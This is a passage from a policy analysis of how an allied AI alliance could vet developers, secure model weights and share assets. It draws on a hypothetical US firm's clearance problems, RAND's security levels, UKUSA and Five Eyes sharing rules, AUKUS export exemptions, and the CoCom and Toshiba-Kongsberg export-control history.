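Suppose Tidewell, a Californian AI developer, wants to join an alliance's top tier and exchange training methods with British and Japanese laboratories. The alliance requires a Top Secret facility clearance. Tidewell has 800 employees from 30 countries, and 300 of them are not US citizens. Its founder and chief executive is Canadian. A Gulf state's investment fund owns 12 percent of the company and can appoint one of its seven directors. Tidewell rents data centres in Virginia and Norway.

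Tidewell cannot start its application because it has no sponsor. Joining an alliance does not provide one, since membership is not a government contract. The Pentagon eventually hires Tidewell to test a classified model, which gives the company a sponsor and a need for access.

The Gulf fund is easier to deal with. Because it can appoint a director, Tidewell needs a security control agreement, an outside director and a security committee. If the fund gave up its seat, a board resolution would probably be enough. The fund might agree, since it would keep its shares and votes. But DCSA would reassess the fund's influence if it also lent Tidewell money for chips or became its largest customer. If the fund gained effective control, Tidewell normally couldn't hold contracts involving Top Secret information, because a foreign government owns the fund.

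The chief executive is a bigger problem. As the most senior manager, he needs a Top Secret clearance, and Canadians cannot get one from the United States. He could step down or become an American citizen. *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a guide from the law firm site Cooley GO, describes another option, setting up a subsidiary solely for government work. Tidewell creates one and puts an American in charge. DCSA then decides whether the parent also needs a clearance. If it does, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's, and the chief executive's nationality becomes an obstacle again.

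Even if DCSA lets the parent stay outside the clearance, the new subsidiary needs Tidewell's 40-person training team, and 15 of its members are foreign and cannot join. The other 25 wait about eight months on average for their clearances. Once cleared, they cannot discuss everything they learn with the 15 colleagues who helped build Tidewell's own models.

The data centres take longest to clear. The Norwegian site cannot come under an American clearance, so Norway would have to clear it and the two governments would have to agree on its use. In Virginia, the landlord's technicians can reach the machines, so Tidewell must either keep them out or get the landlord cleared as well. Accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, and authorising the computer system takes about two more. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing power needed to match a given model would fall to about a quarter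 of its original level in 16 months. Some of the methods Tidewell hoped to exchange could be out of date by the time it was allowed to receive them.

### Why clearing the company does not protect the weights

Tidewell's clearance would cover the Pentagon's secrets but probably not Tidewell's own model. The US government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. If a developer trains a model with its own money, the weights therefore normally fall outside the classification system, however dangerous the model is. Nuclear weapons data are an exception, because the Energy Department can classify some of them even when a private company generates them.

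Congress could pass a similar law for frontier models. This would give the government a clear power to protect them, but under today's staff rules it would also bar Tidewell's 300 foreign employees from their own work. It would be better to start with the ownership check alone. Congress has already moved in this direction for defence contractors. Wifcon's *Sec. 847* reproduces a provision that requires more of them to disclose foreign ownership and requires officials to consider it when awarding contracts.

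A clearance also examines the wrong things for protecting a commercial model's weights. A company can keep a classified document in a safe or on a closed network, but it has to load the weights onto many chips that serve customers over the internet. An inspector who visits every two or three years may confirm that the staff are honest and the doors lock, but cannot detect a network break-in between visits.

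RAND's 2024 report on model weights proposed a more suitable standard, with five security levels defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
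| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND suggested measures for each security level, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, limiting who can access them and hiring outsiders to try to steal them. Level 5, the highest, would require much more isolation, and RAND thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a group of specialists, has been working since 2025 on designs that would make level 5 practical. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the analysis to training methods. They found that attackers of every ability can exploit human contacts, which suggests that vetting staff matters more for protecting methods than for protecting weights.

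AI companies have mostly claimed protection below RAND's top two security levels. In May 2025, Anthropic announced a stricter standard for its Claude Opus 4 model, with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve certain access. The standard was meant to stop criminal gangs and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, which makes it close to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended protection at levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model could do, but this does not show that the company had reached those levels.

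The companies set these standards themselves and could change them. Earlier in the same month, Anthropic had narrowed its definition of the insiders it needed to stop. An alliance could not base a tier on such promises without testing them. The physical and network conditions that BIS once set for validated end users would be a useful start, but they did not include a test of whether a capable state could still get in.

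If the founders require level 5 before a site may hold another member's frontier weights, the top tier could be empty for years. If they accept level 3, they should assume that a determined state can steal whatever they exchange. Until sites can pass an independent test at level 4 or above, it would be safer for each developer to keep its weights at home and give its partners remote access.

### Costs and gains

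Delay seems to be the biggest drawback of personal vetting. A Pentagon official told the March 2026 meeting that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Nearly everyone who waits eight months would therefore have been acceptable on the first day, though vetting may still deter unsuitable people from applying. Some of the delay is avoidable. Another official described an Air Force pilot scheme that cut processing time for one type of intelligence access by 60 to 80 percent and recovered about $100 million a year in lost working time.

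Large firms can bear these costs more easily. A company with 10,000 employees can move an engineer to other work while she waits for clearance, whereas a start-up of 20 may have nothing else for her to do. Secure buildings and security officers also cost a small company more per employee. A US pilot programme is meant to reduce this disadvantage by letting small contractors and universities use a provider's classified systems instead of building their own. It would help a small laboratory study a protected model, but training such a model would take far more computing power than ordinary classified work.

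The value of vetting depends on what a company holds. Vetting is most useful for people who can copy a frontier model's weights or know most of a secret training method, because insiders can get around many technical defences. It does much less for a sales team or researchers who use the model through a monitored connection, so Tidewell might need to vet 60 people instead of 800. An alliance could also let vetted citizens of any inner-tier state fill the sensitive posts, so Tidewell could keep its Canadian chief executive and some of the 15 researchers. Researchers from China would still be excluded, and some might take their skills elsewhere.

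### One certificate or mutual recognition

The alliance could issue a single certificate to companies that meet its standard, or each member could keep issuing its own and accept the others'. A single certificate would spare a company like Tidewell from proving the same things in Washington, London and Tokyo. It would also stop companies from seeking approval in whichever country has the loosest checks. But members would have to create a joint agency and show it sensitive intelligence about companies and their staff, and few governments would let foreign officials decide who may handle their secrets.

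Mutual recognition avoids this because it builds on existing agreements and leaves vetting to the country that knows the applicant best. British officials, for example, can make the best use of British police records. The weakness is that members accept decisions that others made under different rules. If Britain clears the French researcher after six years' residence, the United States has to decide whether to trust her with information that it would not show her if she were in California.

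National authorities should keep vetting people and owners under common minimum rules, as NATO members do. The alliance could also have each member publish a short list of exceptions in advance, so that a French researcher knows before she applies whether an American laboratory can share its work with her. AUKUS has taken a related approach to companies by letting authorised users trade under its licence exemption.

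Data centres are better suited to a single certificate. A joint team can attack a network in Virginia or Norway in the same way, and the result does not depend on anyone's nationality or private life. The certificate should cover a particular site and level and expire after a year, because a new connection to the internet can make last year's result invalid. If a site failed, the certificate would lapse for every member at once, so a developer could not keep receiving weights from Tokyo while it disputed the result with inspectors in Washington.

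## Writing the rules for what members may share

After a data centre is certified, the members still have to decide what to send there and whether the recipient may pass it on. They can share by default and agree on exceptions, or withhold by default and agree on what to release. The Five Eyes countries share intercepted communications with each other by default. Under export law, the default is normally to withhold, although since 2024 the AUKUS countries have allowed most defence trade between them without a licence.

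### The founding agreements of Five Eyes

Five Eyes grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War. In May 1943 the US War Department and the Government Code and Cypher School, Britain's codebreaking organisation at Bletchley Park, agreed to exchange everything they learned about intercepting and breaking the army and air force codes of Germany, Italy and Japan. The Americans took the main responsibility for Japanese codes, and the British for German and Italian ones.

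The British were reading messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine, and worried that a careless remark in Washington could lead the Germans to change it. Britain and the United States therefore adopted common rules on who could see the decrypted messages. American officers also moved to Bletchley Park, where they read the German material and chose what to send home. Similarly, remote access to an AI model can give a partner much of the benefit while the owner keeps the model on its own premises.

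Britain and the United States signed a peacetime agreement, now known as UKUSA, on 5 March 1946. The NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, still regards it as the foundation of the two countries' work together. For decades neither government admitted it existed, according to History News Network's *Details of secret US-UK 'spying pact' released*. Officials in London made the file, The National Archives' *British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1946), public on 25 June 2010.

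The released text has separate rules for products and methods. The parties exchange all products, including intercepted messages, decrypted texts and translations, unless one asks to exclude a subject and the other agrees. They also exchange methods and techniques by default, but either party may withhold a method without the other's consent if its special interests require it, as long as it notifies the other.

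Giving notice is a modest duty, but it matters because a partner that knows something is missing can ask about it, work on the problem itself or offer something in exchange. If the other side could withhold material without saying so, the partner would have to wonder about every gap. An AI alliance could use the same rule for training methods, which companies will be even more reluctant to share than codebreakers were to share theirs.

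A revision in the mid-1950s made the exchange more automatic. Each side would continuously supply raw intercepts, finished reports and technical material without waiting for a request. This helps because analysts cannot request documents they don't know exist. But a thief in one country can also reach secrets from every member. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold Russia intelligence from a Five Eyes network for more than four years before police arrested him in 2012.

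Either party could end the 1946 agreement at any time by giving notice. It has lasted 80 years anyway, probably because the two agencies divided their work and each would find the other's share expensive to replace. Journalists and historians usually say the work is now divided by region, with Australia covering much of Asia and New Zealand the South Pacific, but the governments have not published a current division.

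### How Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined

In 1946 Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then called British Dominions, were neither parties to the agreement nor outsiders. Britain could work with their agencies as long as it kept the Americans informed. The Americans needed British approval before making arrangements with Australia or New Zealand, but only had to ask for Britain's views before making any with Canada. According to the NSA, the agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956.

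Any Dominion agency that took part had to accept the same rules on security and dealing with outsiders. Australia and New Zealand, sponsored by Britain, thus had to follow the rules for years before they became full partners. An AI alliance could admit states to its inner tier similarly. Japan, for instance, might first exchange test results with one inner member that vouched for its security, and receive model weights only after several years without a serious breach. The sponsor would need to face a penalty, such as losing its own access if it had ignored warnings, because otherwise it might vouch for a friendly state too easily.

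### Originator control

Under originator control, whoever supplies information decides who else may receive it. The 1946 agreement included a strict version of this rule. Neither party could deal with a third country on communications intelligence without the other's consent, and both had to approve before information obtained from it could go to third countries. The agreement's existence was also kept secret from those countries.

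Officials apply the rule by marking documents. An American report marked NOFORN may not go to any foreign national. One marked "REL TO USA, GBR" may go to the British but not to the Canadians, and one marked FVEY may go to all five countries. ORCON requires a recipient to ask the originating agency before passing the report on, even to another American agency.

Reports that combine sources are harder to share. If a British analyst uses American and Australian information in one assessment, both countries have to agree before Britain can share the assessment with Japan. Agencies often avoid the delay by writing a second version that leaves out how they obtained the information. AI testers who find a dangerous model could likewise send the full transcript to close allies and a short warning to everyone else.

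A supplier that forgets to use the rule loses control of its information, as Canada did in the case of Maher Arar. In 2002 the United States detained Arar, a Canadian engineer, and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian inquiry found in 2006 that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had given American agencies inaccurate information about him without the usual written conditions on its use.

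A court can also override the rule. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantanamo detainee, although they summarised American intelligence. The order revealed little, because an American court had already made similar findings public. American officials were still unhappy, and in 2013 Parliament passed a law that lets judges hear such evidence in closed sessions. A member of an AI alliance likewise cannot promise absolute secrecy for a partner's test results if its courts or freedom of information law could require it to publish them.

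### The outer circles

The NSA publicly calls its partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand "Second party partners", for example in its *UKUSA Agreement Release*. Most of what the public knows about wider groups comes from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked in 2013.

| Group in the leaked documents | Members besides the Five Eyes |
|---|---|
| Nine Eyes | Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
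| Fourteen Eyes | The same four, plus Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden |
| Pacific group | France, India, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand |
| Third parties | About 30 countries, including most of those above |

Governments have confirmed parts of this account. Norway's military intelligence service, for example, acknowledged in 2013 that it had collected telephone data abroad and shared it with the United States. But governments have not published membership lists or sharing rules for the outer groups, and the leaked lists may be out of date.

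The documents suggest that the outer groups work differently from Five Eyes. They seem to exist for particular regions or subjects, such as military operations in Afghanistan, and a country can belong to more than one. Their members trade information case by case instead of receiving it automatically. They also have less protection from spying. One leaked document stated that the NSA could spy on most third parties and often did, while the second parties were largely exempt.

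Separate groups let the Americans work with Thailand or India on a shared concern without giving either country access to everything else. They also caused some resentment. According to press reports, a leaked document described the Germans as grumpy about being left out of the group of nine. An AI alliance that kept its tiers secret would probably offend fewer governments at first, but governments could not work towards promotion without knowing the rules.

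### New Zealand's reduced access after 1985

In February 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by the USS Buchanan, an American destroyer, because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States ended most military exercises with New Zealand and cut the intelligence it supplied. In August 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty.

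New Zealand stayed in UKUSA throughout. Its signals intelligence agency kept working with the others, and Britain, Canada and Australia kept sending it their own reports. Originator control made this partial demotion possible, because those three countries could share what they had produced but had to leave out American material.

People disagree about how much New Zealand lost. The journalist Nicky Hager argued in a 1996 book that the cuts hardly affected cooperation on signals intelligence, and that it even grew. New Zealand opened a satellite interception station at Waihopai in 1989. If Hager is right, the Americans punished New Zealand mainly by cutting cooperation they could easily do without, and kept the parts they found useful.

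The punishment also failed to change New Zealand's policy. Parliament made the country nuclear-free by law in 1987 and has kept the law since. According to a leaked American cable, the two countries fully restored intelligence ties in August 2009, more than 24 years after the dispute began. Still, they didn't have to end the whole partnership over one disagreement, and they could rebuild it gradually.

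Intelligence suits this treatment because it arrives continuously. In 1985 the Americans could stop sending reports to New Zealand, and the ones it already had soon went out of date. An AI supplier could also stop sending test results or close a remote connection, but it could not recall weights or methods it had already handed over.

### The AUKUS licence exemption

UKUSA covers secrets that governments produce, but companies make most military technology, and they normally need export licences to share it. In December 2023 Congress told the president to exempt most defence trade with Australia and Britain from this requirement if the two countries had export controls comparable to American ones, as Mondaq's *Export control exemptions facilitate US defense and sensitive technology trade* explains. The exemption took effect on 1 September 2024.

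It applies to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exports of weapons and military know-how. Under the final version, US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), an exporter needs no licence if a transfer meets these conditions:

- It takes place within, or goes to, the territory of the three countries.
- Each party is an eligible American company registered with the State Department, a national government department or an authorised user.
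- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- The value is below the level at which the State Department must notify Congress, and the transfer does not involve making major military equipment abroad.

An authorised user is an Australian or British organisation that both its own government and the United States have approved. It must accept compliance terms before the vetting starts. American companies skip this process because their ordinary registration is enough.

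The Excluded Technology List covers much missile technology, certain anti-tamper devices, some classified countermeasures, and know-how for crewed submarines. It also covers naval nuclear propulsion, but the three governments share that under a treaty. The first draft would also have excluded some source code. The US Department of State dropped this restriction in its interim rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), and the change should help joint work on military software.

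Exporters still have to check that the recipient is on the list, keep records and attach a statement restricting where the item may go. Classified items need the usual security arrangements. A dual national who works for an authorised user and holds a Secret-level clearance from any of the three countries can receive classified items, according to National Law Review's *DDTC issues long awaited rule implementing AUKUS*. This rule is looser than the one American companies face at home.

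The exemption removes licences for transfers within the group of three countries, but the United States keeps originator control over transfers outside it. A British company needs American permission to send Japan an American component it received under the exemption, or something it made itself from American technical data. One commenter proposed letting the country of re-export approve transfers to NATO and Five Eyes partners, but the US Department of State refused. In December 2025, the department added a separate exemption for some contractors who support the three countries' forces abroad.

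Canada is outside the arrangement, although it belongs to Five Eyes and has an older, narrower exemption. When asked to include Canada, the State Department replied that Congress had not provided for this.

### How Australia and Britain changed their laws

Australia passed the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act in 2024 to meet the American condition. The act created offences for giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia, for passing Australian items from one foreign country to another, and for supplying certain military services to foreigners. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. Australia began enforcing the new offences on 1 March 2025. It also created a national exemption for transfers to Britain and the United States.

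Australian companies and universities can therefore share controlled technology more freely with two partner countries, but face tighter restrictions on sharing it with anyone else. A researcher in Melbourne may now need a permit to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same building, unless an exception applies. An AI alliance would likewise make sharing easier between members and harder with outsiders.

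Britain needed a smaller change. The National Security Act 2023 had already made it a crime to disclose protected information for the benefit of a foreign power. Britain then issued an open general licence, a standing permission that replaces individual licences for eligible exports to Australia and the United States. The defence ministry estimated that the reforms would cover up to £500 million of British exports a year, according to European Security & Defence's *AUKUS trade breakthrough* (2024).

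According to Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*, the American government judged that these changes satisfied the law. The offer probably worked because Australia knew specifically what it had to do and what it would get. The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration don't know either of these things.

### Whether sharing became faster

Australian companies have taken up the exemption widely. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II Advanced Capabilities webinar transcript* (2026), an official reports that by the middle of the year about 620 Australian organisations had registered and had given nearly 2,500 notices of intended transfers. Licence-free exports had passed $460 million, presumably in Australian dollars, though some of these exports would have gone ahead under the old permits too.

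British companies have been slower to become authorised users. A trade association told MPs that Britain had about 250 in October 2025, against about 600 in Australia. The same witness said some applications had taken four to six months, but thought this had fallen to about one month (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Other witnesses blamed a cultural reluctance to deal with anything connected with ITAR, and noted that Australian firms had more experience of working with the Americans on ITAR.

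The State Department checked a sample of licence requests for the two countries against the Excluded Technology List. About 18 percent were for items on the list, and the department processed those in an average of 16.6 days. The list did not block the other 82 percent, although some of those transfers might have failed another condition, such as the requirement that the recipient be an authorised user.

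Some exporters seem to apply for licences they do not need. In February 2026 senior Australian and American officials exchanged letters encouraging companies to use exemptions instead of applying for licences by default, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026). But a company that misreads the list and wrongly relies on an exemption breaks the law, so a cautious compliance officer has good reason to wait a few weeks for a licence and let the government decide.

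Companies disagree about how much has changed. An executive at Babcock, a British defence contractor that works on submarines, told the committee that the exemption let it do things "a little faster". Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems saw less effect on the submarine programme, much of which runs under treaties between the governments. In September 2025, one MP said companies were telling him they "still cannot really do anything", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum UK Parliament Hears* (2025).

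The exemption has probably sped up routine transfers for companies that use it, but the improvement is hard to measure. Most of the evidence comes from officials who designed the system or trade bodies that represent its users. A fair test would compare delivery times for similar projects before and after September 2024.

Other delays have become more visible since licences stopped being the main obstacle. The three countries classify documents differently and do not always accept each other's staff clearances. Companies also complain about separate cyber security standards. Even when no licence is needed, the Pentagon may have to decide whether to release its own technology to a foreign government. It had finished 26 of 33 planned reforms to that process by May 2026, according to GAO.

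In April 2026 the Defence Committee called progress on AUKUS's advanced technology work "inadequate" and warned that the work was losing credibility. Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026), which summarises the committee's findings, says the MPs wanted to wait to admit more countries until the original three had something to show. A month later the three governments announced their first "signature project", a set of payloads for underwater drones, with deliveries from 2027.

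Witnesses had told the committee that this side of AUKUS lacked a plan, money of its own and a central project like the submarines. If they were right, export licences were not the only obstacle to sharing. Members of an AI alliance could likewise share very little, even under excellent rules, if they had no funded reason to do so.

### AI work under AUKUS

AUKUS's second pillar, its advanced technology programme, has eight working groups, including one on AI and autonomy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*. The British government reported that during an April 2023 trial in Wiltshire, the three countries exchanged AI models between their drones and retrained the models in flight.

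In July 2025, during Exercise Talisman Sabre, the three countries used AI on an Australian P-8 patrol aircraft for the first time. The software processed data from their sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* claims that the software let crews find submarines faster than human operators could alone. At the same exercise, the partners used robotic vehicles running jointly developed models to detect and delay a simulated amphibious landing.

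These are real cases of allies exchanging working AI models. But governments commissioned these models for narrow military jobs, and the armed forces run them on their own equipment. A thief who stole the sonobuoy software would learn something about how the allies hunt submarines, but wouldn't get a general system that could also write malicious code or advise on chemistry. The trials were also short and supervised by the military, so they provide little evidence about whether a partner could guard a frontier model for years.

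### What each tier could receive

The UKUSA and AUKUS rules suggest treating different assets differently. In the table below, "precedent" means governments or companies already share AI this way, "partial" means they have done something close, and "proposed" means nobody is known to have done it.

| Asset | Inner tier | Middle tier | Outer tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Full results, including prompts that defeated safeguards (partial) | Findings and general methods (precedent) | Public warnings (precedent) |
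| Remote model access | Restricted models, some before release (partial) | Restricted models for approved uses (proposed) | Models on general sale (precedent) |
| Weights in a partner's secure site | Partner runs the site (precedent for narrow military models, proposed for frontier models) | Supplier runs locked machines on the partner's territory (partial) | None |
| Training methods | Exchange by default, with notice of anything withheld (proposed) | Exchange within named joint projects (proposed) | Published research (precedent) |

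Sharing test results has the best precedents. The British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, agreed in April 2024 to work together. Later that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings. A wider network of about ten institutes, including those of Japan, Singapore and Kenya, has also run joint tests. But these bodies cooperate voluntarily, and no published agreement requires them to share everything they find.

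The same joint tests are a partial precedent for giving inner members early remote access, because the developers let a foreign government's testers use unreleased models. There is no comparable precedent for the middle tier. Pax Silica's founders promised only to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access, and the American order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 made no exception for those partners.

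American cloud companies already run closed American models in data centres in Europe and Asia, so the table lists locked machines as a partial precedent. The cloud company controls the hardware, and the host country's government has no right to the weights. A middle-tier state might accept this for its civil service because its data would stay in the country. The state would gain little independence, since the supplier could still switch the machines off.

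The nearest precedent for sharing training methods is the UKUSA rule on codebreaking techniques. No similar rule exists for AI, though the SCSP proposal for an inner group modelled on Five Eyes implies that members would exchange training methods.

An inner member should not automatically receive everything in its column. The New Zealand case suggests starting with assets a supplier can cut off and sharing weights and methods last.

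### Where the comparison with intelligence breaks down

A leaked intelligence report reveals its contents and perhaps how the information was obtained, whereas stolen model weights give the thief a working capability that can be used for purposes neither the thief nor the developer had in mind at the time. Weights lose some commercial value as better models appear, much as reports go out of date, but a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so when it is five years old.

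The wartime allies shared capabilities as well as reports, which makes the difference smaller. Britain gave the US Navy details of the bombe, the machine that Bletchley Park used to work out Enigma settings, and the Navy built more than 100 of its own. Building them took engineers, factories and months of work, which limited who could have benefited from a leak, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only suitable chips to run the model.

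Ownership is a harder problem. The governments that signed UKUSA owned what they promised to exchange. The American government can promise its own test results, but it would have to buy the weights of Tidewell, the Californian developer from the clearance example, persuade the company to share them or pass a law before it could promise those. Tidewell would also worry that a British or Japanese laboratory would use its methods to compete with it. The 1946 agreement dealt with a similar worry by requiring the other party's consent before anyone could exploit the information commercially. A rule like that would defeat the purpose of sharing for laboratories that want better methods to improve the products they sell.

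AUKUS is the better model here because it deals with property that companies own. The exemption permits them to share but does not require it. A British contractor still has to pay for an American design, and the two firms agree by contract how each may use it. An AI alliance could combine the two approaches by requiring governments to share what they produce and letting companies choose whether to share what they own.

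Originator control is also hard to apply to a model that two parties have changed. Suppose Tidewell places a model at a secure site near Canberra, and the Australian navy trains it further on secret sonar recordings. The new weights contain both Tidewell's work and Australian secrets. Tidewell would need Australia's consent to take them back to California, and Australia would need Tidewell's consent to send them to Britain. If the parties copied the AUKUS rule on items made from American technical data, Washington would also have a say.

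They could reduce the problem by keeping the navy's additions in a separate file, called an adapter, which changes how the original model behaves when loaded with it. Australia would own the adapter and Tidewell the original. Britain could get the adapter from Australia and use it with its own licensed copy of the model. This would not help if the partners trained a model together from the start, so in that case they should settle who controls the model before training begins.

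The AUKUS exemption would also be hard to copy for model weights. Australia changed its laws because the United States offered to lift a licence requirement that delayed Australian companies and cost them money. Commercial model weights have had no such requirement in practice since May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce its control on them. Unless some other restriction applies, Tidewell can probably send its weights to a business partner in London without a licence, even if the partner guards them poorly. To use the AUKUS method, an alliance would first have to control the weights of the most capable models, which developers would resist, and then waive the control for authorised users with certified sites. Members could exchange test results without such a control, because government testers already produce many of them and could share the secret parts under existing security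 agreements.

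## Making members' export controls match and catching breaches

Rules on what members may pass to each other do little good if an outsider can buy the same thing from one of them. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American machine-tool maker, applied for a licence to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. US officials refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, then changed their minds after deciding that the Soviets could get similar presses from France. The sale also needed approval from America's allies, who turned it down because France had never admitted supplying anything comparable. Investigators found that the French had exported such machines without asking the allies. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), the Soviet Union got arguably sensitive technology and the American company lost the sale.

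A state that refuses a sale on its own loses the business, while the buyer may lose only the time it takes to find another supplier. Officials who expect this have a reason to approve the sale, so the whole group can drift towards the rules of its least strict member. Even when members share a control list, as France and the United States already did in 1976, they also have to look equally hard for exporters who cheat.

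The problem is worst for goods that several members make or can resell. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so a Chinese factory cannot buy one elsewhere if the Dutch government blocks the sale, but resellers can ship Nvidia's chips to China through almost any country with a port.

### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The allies in the Cyril Bath case belonged to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States and six European countries set it up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the communist states. When it closed in March 1994, it had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and almost all of NATO.

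*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how it worked. CoCom had separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members argued mainly about the industrial goods, for which they had three levels of control:

- Exporters could not sell the most sensitive items unless every member approved an exception.
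- They could sell some items up to a fixed quantity.
- They could sell others freely, but their government had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale.

The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958. Members reviewed it every few years and mostly updated the technical descriptions.

Delegates met every week in Paris to consider requests for exceptions. Any member could block another member's sale, but this seldom happened. In 1977 the delegates considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. American exporters made about half of all requests, many of them for computers. The low refusal rate may understate the veto's effect, because a company had little reason to submit a request it expected them to reject, and governments settled some of the hardest cases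 privately.

The veto also caused delay. Members were supposed to decide within 18 days, with short extensions allowed, but American officials often took much longer. Some foreign companies suspected the officials of holding up rivals to help American exporters, although a slow bureaucracy explains the delays just as well. An alliance could avoid this suspicion by treating a member's silence as consent after a fixed period.

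CoCom had no treaty and may not even have had a written founding agreement. It could not inspect anyone or impose penalties. Each government wrote the controls into its own law and prosecuted its own companies. Kempe and Lachica (1984), in *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, reported that CoCom's headquarters had no plaque or entry in the Paris phone directory. German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a formal treaty would probably destroy CoCom, because some members, notably France, would refuse to acknowledge it in public.

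Members complied at first partly because they needed American money. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. A 1951 US law threatened to cut off aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist states, though no president ever did. By 1955 trade with the East exceeded the aid, and the threat was no longer effective.

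The members stayed anyway. None of them wanted to arm the Soviet Union, and Japan could cite CoCom's list when a powerful neighbour pressed it to sell something sensitive. They also became stricter when they felt threatened. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded them to stop granting exceptions, according to the National Academies. An AI alliance could use access to chips as the United States once used aid, but CoCom's history suggests that members also need to agree about the danger.

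### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

CoCom's best-known failure began when John Walker, an American naval officer spying for the Soviet Union, revealed that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Quieter propellers need very precisely shaped blades, so Soviet buyers looked for Western machines that could cut them.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba electronics group, agreed to supply four milling machines. Kongsberg Trade, part of a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, agreed to supply the computers to guide them. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* gives the price as $17.4 million. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across.

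The machines could move in nine directions, or axes, at once, well beyond what CoCom allowed. Both companies told their governments that the machines had two axes and were going to a civilian site in Leningrad. Wrubel notes that the model Toshiba Machine named on its application did not appear in its sales brochures, but Japanese licensing officials did not question it. Nobody checked that the machines on the ship were the ones on the licence. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four smaller machines with five axes.

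Western governments did not learn of the sale until 1985, and accounts differ on how they found out. Japanese officials said the Moscow manager of Wako Koeki, a small trading firm that had arranged the deal, demanded money to keep quiet and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid him. Pentagon officials said they had pieced it together from a series of clues. In both accounts, routine export checks did not uncover the sale.

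Toshiba later hired two law firms to investigate. They found that Toshiba Machine's top managers had knowingly authorised the sales, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* adds that the investigators described silenced whistle-blowers and burned records.

### Penalties, and the dispute over the damage

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with Soviet-bloc countries for a year, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned. A Japanese court found Toshiba Machine and two executives guilty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. It fined the company 2 million yen, then about $16,000, and suspended the executives' prison sentences. The fine was less than a thousandth of the contract's value, so the trading ban and the scandal must have hurt far more.

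Norway closed Kongsberg Trade and prosecuted its manager. Norway and Japan also improved their export controls. Japan raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway, which had only six licensing officials, proposed to hire more and to check shipments against planned exports.

American politicians wanted to punish the companies too. The Senate voted to ban all Toshiba products for up to five years, even though Toshiba denied that anyone at the parent company had known of the sales. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions, arguing in a paper now in the CIA archive that better controls in Japan and Norway would do more good. In 1988 Congress settled on a three-year ban on imports from the two companies that had made the sale, and limited US government purchases from their parent companies.

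The threat probably helped. The Christian Science Monitor reported that heavy American pressure and public exposure pushed Japan to investigate and prosecute. But Japan and Norway had kept their export offices thinly staffed for years because CoCom gave them no reason to hire more people.

Estimates of the harm are much less certain than the facts of the sale. One Pentagon official said the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and the United States would need to spend $25–30 billion over 15 to 20 years to recover its lead. Another estimate put the cost of modifying detection equipment at more than $10 billion. These figures are valid only if the machines made the submarines quieter, and American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the propellers had become quieter before the sale.

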